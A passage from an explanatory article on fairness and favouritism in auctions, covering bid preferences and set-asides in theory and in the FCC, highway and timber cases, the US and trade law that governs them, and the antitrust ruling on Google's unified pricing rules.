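| Imitation perfection | The rule | Equal average payoffs in every equilibrium for bidders with equal priors and equal values |
| Flexible reserve price | The outcome, through a truthful rule | Bidders who exchange values exchange outcomes |
| Arozamena and colleagues' constraint | The outcome | Bidders who exchange values exchange outcomes |

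Only one of Deb and Pai's proposals, that no bidder may pay more than her value, concerns payments in equilibrium.

A restriction on outcomes addresses discrimination more directly, but a regulator sees bids, not values. This hardly matters in a truthful auction, where the bids are the values. It matters a great deal in other auctions, because Azrieli and Jain showed that symmetric rules allow many discriminatory outcomes in Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Arozamena and colleagues can impose their constraint directly on outcomes because their bidders share a prior, so a symmetric auction has a natural equilibrium in which everyone uses the same bidding strategy. Imitation perfection gives a reason to expect that equilibrium. Mass and colleagues prove that if bidders share a prior and bids have an upper limit, an imitation-perfect auction has only one equilibrium in which higher values never lead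 to lower bids. A principal who worries about a biased official could therefore insist on a first-price auction and let the official choose only the reserve price.

When priors differ, the regulator has to choose which kind of fairness to enforce. A first-price auction is imitation-perfect, but Ben can win with a value of 35 against Ana's 40 and win again if they swap values, so their outcomes do not swap with their values. In a second-price auction with truthful bids, the outcomes do swap, but the auction is not imitation-perfect because Ben could not have won at the price Ana paid.

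## What happens when auctions openly favour some bidders?

Many governments openly favour certain bidders. Some use a *bid preference*, which adjusts the bids of a named group before they are compared with the rest. Others use a *set-aside*, which reserves a contract for the group. The favoured firms are usually small, domestic, or owned by people who have faced discrimination.

In theory, favouring some bidders can save the government money, even though it sometimes means passing over the best bid. The evidence from real auctions is mixed, mostly because preferences also change who chooses to bid.

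### Making strong firms bid harder

McAfee and McMillan (1989), in *Government procurement and international trade*, apply Myerson's optimal auction to a government that buys from firms whose costs it does not know. In place of the virtual value, each firm has

J(c) = c + G(c)/g(c),

where c is the firm's cost, G is the distribution that the government believes the cost comes from, and g is its density. A government that wants to pay as little as possible should buy from the firm with the lowest J, which need not be the firm with the lowest cost.

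Suppose a city wants to resurface a road. A large firm's cost is uniformly distributed between $100,000 and $200,000, and a small firm's between $140,000 and $240,000. The city holds a reverse second-price auction, in which the lower bid wins and the winner receives the other firm's bid, up to a ceiling of $200,000. Each firm does best by bidding its cost.

Here J is 2c − 100 for the large firm and 2c − 140 for the small one, so the two values are equal when the small firm's cost is 20 higher. The city should therefore subtract 20 from the small firm's bid before comparing. If the small firm wins, it receives the large firm's bid plus 20. The ceiling now applies to the adjusted bids.

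If the costs are 130 and 180, the large firm wins with or without the preference, but its payment falls from 180 to 160. If they are 130 and 145, the preference makes the small firm win, and the city pays 150 instead of 145. The first effect is larger on average:

| Average result | No preference | Credit of 20 for the small firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price the city pays | 185.6 | 182.9 |
| Cost of doing the work | 146.4 | 147.9 |
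| Large firm's profit | 35.6 | 26.5 |
| Small firm's profit | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Small firm's chance of winning | 18% | 32% |

The city and the small firm both gain at the large firm's expense, although the work itself costs slightly more.

McAfee and McMillan prove that treating two groups alike is optimal only in the very special case where one group's distribution function is a constant multiple of the other's. Their argument supports favouring whichever group is weaker, so a government that wants to pay as little as possible should favour foreign firms in industries where domestic firms have lower costs. It should favour domestic firms in every industry only if it cares about their profits as much as about its own money.

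They also simulated auctions with two domestic and two foreign firms. When the domestic firms' costs were 50% higher on average, the best preference was 16.6%, and it reduced the government's cost by only 1.5%. As a rule of thumb, the best preference was about a third of the cost gap. A badly chosen preference can raise the government's cost by more than a good one lowers it. With two domestic and five foreign firms, where the domestic firms had a 10% cost advantage, giving them a 25% preference raised the government's cost by 9.6%. Excluding foreign firms is worse still. When there were two domestic firms whose costs were 50% higher, exclusion raised the average price from about 161, under a 10% preference, to 250.

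### When bidding is a choice

These calculations take the number of bidders as given. But preparing a bid is expensive, and a firm that expects a handicap may stay away. In *On discrimination in auctions with endogenous entry*, Jehiel and Lamy model a seller who announces her rules before bidders decide whether to enter. They distinguish *entrants*, who come from groups with several potential members, from *incumbents*, who are individual buyers and, in the main case, always take part. They describe a sale, but the same reasoning applies to purchases.

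Their argument for entrants has three steps.

1. Entrants keep coming as long as their average profit in the auction exceeds the cost of entering. Once enough have come, the two are equal.
2. Entrants therefore gain nothing on balance, whatever the rules. If the seller has no use for the item herself, her average revenue is the winner's average value minus everybody's entry costs.
3. The seller can raise her revenue only by increasing that difference. Passing over the bidder with the highest value reduces it.

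Suppose three bidders each spend 5 to enter an auction and expect to break even. If the winner values the item at 80 on average, the seller earns an average of 80 − 15 = 65. If she favours weak bidders, and three bidders still enter but the winner's average value falls to 76, she earns 76 − 15 = 61. The handicap cannot transfer profit from strong entrants to the seller, because they have none left after the cost of entering.

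When there are no incumbents, the best choice is a second-price auction whose reserve price equals the seller's own value for the item. This auction gives the item to whoever values it most. An entrant's average profit also equals what her presence adds to total value, so she has the right incentive to enter.

Incumbents differ from entrants because their profits can stay above their entry costs. Jehiel and Lamy show that the seller should compare an incumbent's virtual value with the entrants' actual values. For example, if an incumbent's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, a value of 80 counts as 60, so the incumbent loses to an entrant with a value of 65. The seller should handicap incumbents even if they are weak, and treat all entrants alike even if some are much stronger.

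When there are a few potential entrants, this describes only the equilibrium the seller likes best, and others may exist. It is the only equilibrium if each group has very many potential entrants and incumbents' entry costs are low enough.

*Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) gives an example that shows how much a single strong bidder can matter. A large firm's value is uniform between 0 and 30, and two small firms' values are uniform between 0 and 10. Each firm must spend 0.75 to learn its value and enter a second-price auction.

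| Rule | Who enters | Average revenue | Average value minus entry costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open to all on equal terms | The large firm | 0 | 14.25 |
| Set-aside for small firms | Both small firms | 3.33 | 5.17 |
| Small firms' bids count triple | All three | 8.33 | 10.25 |

When all firms bid on equal terms, the small firms stay away and the large firm gets the item free. Both kinds of favouritism raise revenue, though they waste some of the item's value. But if there were a second large firm, both would enter an open auction and the average price would be 10, so a set-aside would reduce revenue by two thirds.

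### Credits for paging licences

In autumn 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 30 regional licences for advanced paging services. Firms controlled by women or minorities received a 40% credit on certain licences and could pay in instalments over ten years. Together, these terms halved what the firms had to pay. They won 11 of the licences.

In a newspaper article, *The Case for Affirmative Action*, Ayres and Cramton (1995) estimated that the government earned $15 million, or 5%, more after subtracting the subsidies than it had in a summer auction of similar licences with much smaller preferences. They estimated the gain at $45 million in a longer study, *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity* (1996).

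Their clearest evidence is the bidding on five licences. PageMart had offered $76 million for them, and its rivals had stopped bidding. Prices for the licences with credits then rose so high that PCS Development, a minority-controlled firm, began to bid against PageMart instead. PageMart still won, but paid $93 million.

Ayres and Cramton explain the effect with an example in which four bidders compete for two licences and each wants one. Two strong bidders would pay up to $100 million and two weak ones up to $50 million. In an open auction, the strong bidders get the licences for just over $50 million each. If the government reserves one licence for the weak bidders, the strong ones compete for the other and push its price to nearly $100 million. Revenue rises from about $100 million to about $150 million.

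However, the example has exactly as many licences as strong bidders. With a third strong bidder, an open auction would raise $200 million, and the set-aside would cost the government $50 million. Ayres and Cramton argue that the actual auction resembled their example, because investors avoided companies without experience in personal communications, which left few strong rivals. PageMart's bids support this, but a 5% difference between two auctions held months apart is weak evidence, because demand for licences could have changed in between.

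Comparing bids also leaves out what happens after the auction. In a 2005 paper for the Congressional Budget Office, Musick points out that some licence winners failed to meet their financial or operating obligations, and that the government sometimes faced long delays before it could auction the licences again. Few minority-owned firms succeeded in the FCC's later auctions. *Channeling Diversity in the Public Spectrum* examines 28,354 applicants over about a decade and finds that minorities owned one in ten of the applicants, one in thirteen of the qualified bidders and fewer than one in fourteen of the winners.

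### Small firms on California's roads

California gives small firms a 5% preference on road contracts that use only state money, but not on contracts with federal aid. Marion (2007), in *Are bid preferences benign?*, compared the two and found that costs were 3.8% higher on the state-funded contracts, mainly because the preference made large, low-cost firms less likely to bid.

*Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions* (Krasnokutskaya and Seim, 2011) studies auctions that favour small firms. If the lowest bid from a large firm is $1 million, a small firm can win with any bid below $1.05 million, and it receives the full amount of its bid. To qualify as small, a firm must be independent and have fewer than 100 employees and average yearly receipts of at most $10 million. Krasnokutskaya and Seim estimated firms' costs from the bids on state-funded projects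 between 2002 and 2005, then simulated the same auctions without the preference.

The state wanted 25% of its spending to go to small firms, which won 39% of the contracts but only 15% of the money because most of their contracts were small. The preference changed the winner in 5% of auctions. Krasnokutskaya and Seim estimate that it raised the state's costs by about 0.5%, raised small firms' average profits by about 10%, and lowered large firms' by about 8%. About half of the increase in small firms' chances of winning came from changes in who bid.

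Different methods may explain the difference between 0.5% and 3.8%. State-funded and federally aided contracts can differ in ways other than the preference, which could distort Marion's comparison. Krasnokutskaya and Seim avoid this problem, but their simulations hold fixed the list of firms that bought each project's plans, so they leave out any large firm that the preference discouraged from buying them.

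Their results for a typical medium-sized urban repair project show why entry matters. They looked for the discount that would minimise the state's cost, first with a fixed set of bidders and then with firms free to choose whether to bid.

| Assumption | Cheapest discount | Predicted change in cost | Change once firms respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidders stay the same | 20% for small firms | −0.1% | +3.2% |
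| Firms choose whether to bid | 50% for large firms | −2.2% | −2.2% |

When the set of bidders is fixed, the best policy is to favour firms with higher costs, which agrees with McAfee and McMillan. When firms can decide whether to bid, the best policy is to favour those with lower costs. Large firms put the most pressure on prices, so the state gains more by attracting another large firm than by using small rivals to make the existing large firms bid lower.

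A state that wants to help small firms will also choose the wrong discount if it ignores how the discount changes who bids. Krasnokutskaya and Seim calculate that a discount of about 15% would give small firms roughly 25% of spending, partly by bringing in more of them, and would raise costs by about 1.4%. A state that assumed the bidders would stay the same would instead choose a discount of about 45%, expecting costs to rise by 1.4%. That discount would drive away enough large firms to raise costs by 6.6%.

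A 50% discount for large firms does not fit Jehiel and Lamy's advice to treat all entrants alike. But the five sample projects that Krasnokutskaya and Seim examine had only five to seven potential bidders each, and the cost of preparing a bid varied between firms. Firms with low bid preparation costs could still make a profit, so the state could gain by changing the terms on which they competed.

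### Reserving timber or subsidising bids

The US Forest Service sells timber, so it wants high bids. It reserved some sales, called set-asides, for small firms, mostly logging companies, and excluded the large mills. Athey and colleagues studied 1,330 sales in California, 163 of them set-asides. They estimated firms' values and entry costs from the unrestricted sales alone and used them to predict the outcomes of the set-asides. The predictions came within 5% of the actual number of bidders and within 2% of the actual prices, which is a good reason to trust their simulations of other policies.

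Set-asides reduced revenue on the reserved sales by about 5% and the total value created by about 17%. The losses would have been 30% and 28% if more small firms had not entered the bidding. With the mills excluded, the average number of small bidders rose from 2.6 to 4.7, which restored most of the competition. Value was still lost despite the extra bidders, because a logging company often had less use for the timber than a mill would have had.

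Athey and colleagues then simulated a 6% subsidy in every sale. A small firm that wins with a bid of $106,000 pays only $100,000.

| Average per sale | No preference | Actual set-asides | 6% subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per thousand board feet | $98.30 | $97.70 | $101.90 |
| Value created per thousand board feet | $119.30 | $116.60 | $119.10 |
| Timber won by small firms, thousand board feet | 1,818 | 2,224 | 2,278 |
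| Small firms' profit | $59,200 | $72,800 | $75,300 |
| Large firms' profit | $213,300 | $188,500 | $185,100 |

Compared with the set-asides, the subsidy gives small firms slightly more timber and profit, raises revenue by 4% and wastes almost no value. Only the large firms lose, by less than 2%. Revenue keeps rising as the subsidy increases, at least until the subsidy reaches 20%.

Most of the extra revenue comes from entry. In the sales open to everyone, a 5% subsidy would raise the average price from $98.50 to only $98.90 if the same firms took part. When more small firms enter in response, the price rises to $101.50.

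Unlike a subsidy, a set-aside guarantees small firms a certain amount of timber, but over 1,330 sales the subsidy was very unlikely to leave them with less. Athey and colleagues say the guarantee may matter more in a one-off auction, such as a sale of radio spectrum. The Forest Service could also improve its set-asides by reserving the sales where mills had the least advantage. This would waste almost no value, though it would raise 3% less revenue than the subsidy.

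Preferences look much better in the timber results than in the highway results, and Jehiel and Lamy's distinction helps to explain why. In most timber sales, the mills had a large advantage and, in the model that Athey and colleagues estimated, always took part. They were incumbents, so handicapping them raised revenue. In California's highway auctions, large firms had a smaller advantage, and some stopped bidding when the state handicapped them. Before adopting a preference, a government therefore needs to know which firms are weak and which would stay away because of it.

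### Which preferences are legal?

US law readily allows preferences based on a firm's size, such as California's road preference and the timber set-asides, but preferences based on race must pass a much stricter test. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), a Colorado firm had offered the lowest price for guardrails on a federal highway project. The main contractor hired another firm because the government paid a bonus for using subcontractors it considered disadvantaged, and it presumed that members of several racial minorities were disadvantaged. The Supreme Court held that any racial classification by government, including the federal government, must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. It sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

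Ayres and Cramton conclude that the $45 million revenue gain does not by itself justify affirmative action under the Constitution, although it shows that preferences justified on other grounds may cost less than people think. After *Adarand*, the FCC removed the preferences for women and minorities from its next major auction and favoured small firms instead.

California went further and banned such preferences through Proposition 209, which voters adopted in 1996 and which also covers public employment and education. In 2020, voters rejected a proposal to repeal it. The ban does not affect preferences for small firms, and it exempts measures the state must take to keep federal money.

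Much of that money came with the federal Disadvantaged Business Enterprise programme for transport projects. The programme works mainly through subcontracts. A state sets a goal for the share of a contract that should go to certified firms, and the main contractor must meet the goal or show that it made a good-faith effort. For decades, the rules presumed that women and members of certain minorities were disadvantaged. In 2024 a federal court in Kentucky barred the Department of Transportation from using that presumption on contracts that the two firms suing it were bidding for.

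In October 2025 the department abolished the presumption nationwide through an interim rule, which requires all owners to prove their own disadvantage without relying on race or sex. States must reassess every certified firm before they can set goals for contracts again. A federal court in Tennessee had already ruled against the same presumption in 2023, ending its use in the Small Business Administration's programme of set-asides for disadvantaged firms. Both programmes can still favour disadvantaged owners, but officials must examine each owner's circumstances instead of relying on group membership.

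The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement forbids members to discriminate against one another's suppliers, but only in purchases that they have agreed to include and that exceed certain values. The United States joined on terms that exempt set-asides and price preferences for small and minority-owned businesses. The Buy American Act, which favours domestic products, still applies to purchases that trade agreements do not cover. Its preference for civilian purchases was 6% when McAfee and McMillan wrote, or 12% for small firms, and the government raised these figures to 20% and 30% in 2021.

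McAfee and McMillan's results suggest that a ban on preferences can make a government pay more. But Mattoo (1996), in *The Government Procurement Agreement*, concludes that the agreement's non-discrimination rules are close to the best ones for the world as a whole. One reason for the difference is that a preference saves a government money partly by taking profits from foreign firms, which does not benefit the world. Mattoo also values the agreement because it lets countries monitor one another's officials, whom taxpayers cannot easily supervise.

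A ban on open preferences may also encourage hidden ones. McAfee and McMillan describe how European and Japanese governments of the 1980s favoured domestic firms without any stated formula, by allowing very little time for bids, requiring bidders to be resident, or writing technical requirements that foreign firms could hardly meet. With an open preference of 6%, foreign firms at least know how far they must underbid their domestic rivals.

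### Google's unified pricing rules

In online advertising, publishers complained because they could not treat bidders differently. Websites sell advertising space in auctions held while a page loads. Many publishers ran these auctions with Google's software, and many of the bids came through Google's exchange, AdX. Publishers could set reserve prices, called price floors, and some set higher floors for Google's buyers than for others. In 2019 Google introduced unified pricing rules, which stopped publishers from setting different floors for different buyers.

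Google, which ran the auction and also represented some of the bidders, imposed the rules that made reserve prices anonymous. The publisher, who was the seller, did not choose them. A publisher has good reasons to want different reserve prices for different bidders. Myerson's auction sets a higher reserve price for Ana than for Ben because her values tend to be higher, and Jehiel and Lamy would handicap a buyer who always takes part. Google's buyers plausibly tended to have higher values and always took part. With a single reserve price, a publisher had to choose between shutting out weaker buyers and selling to Google's buyers too cheaply.

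In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' advertising software and for advertising exchanges, and unlawfully tied the two products together. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists the unified pricing rules among the policies that strengthened the monopoly and gave Google control over how publishers priced their space. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains that the judge considered the combined effect of Google's conduct instead of assessing each act in isolation. The ruling therefore does not make every uniform reserve price suspect.

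The Justice Department and a group of states wanted Google to sell its exchange and its software for publishers. Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order the sale and instead ordered changes in Google's conduct. The Department of Justice (2026) welcomed the order, which requires Google to integrate its products closely with those of its rivals. Montoya argues that the order changes very little for Google's monopolies.

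The order appears to end the unified pricing rules. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* says Google must withdraw them. Google had already proposed this, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*.

The Justice Department has left open an appeal against the refusal to break up the business, as Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports. Google is pursuing its own appeal and has asked a New York court to pause a related trial. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* describes the publishers' efforts to keep that trial on schedule. If the pricing rules disappear, publishers will again be able to ask Google's buyers for a higher price than other buyers for the same space.
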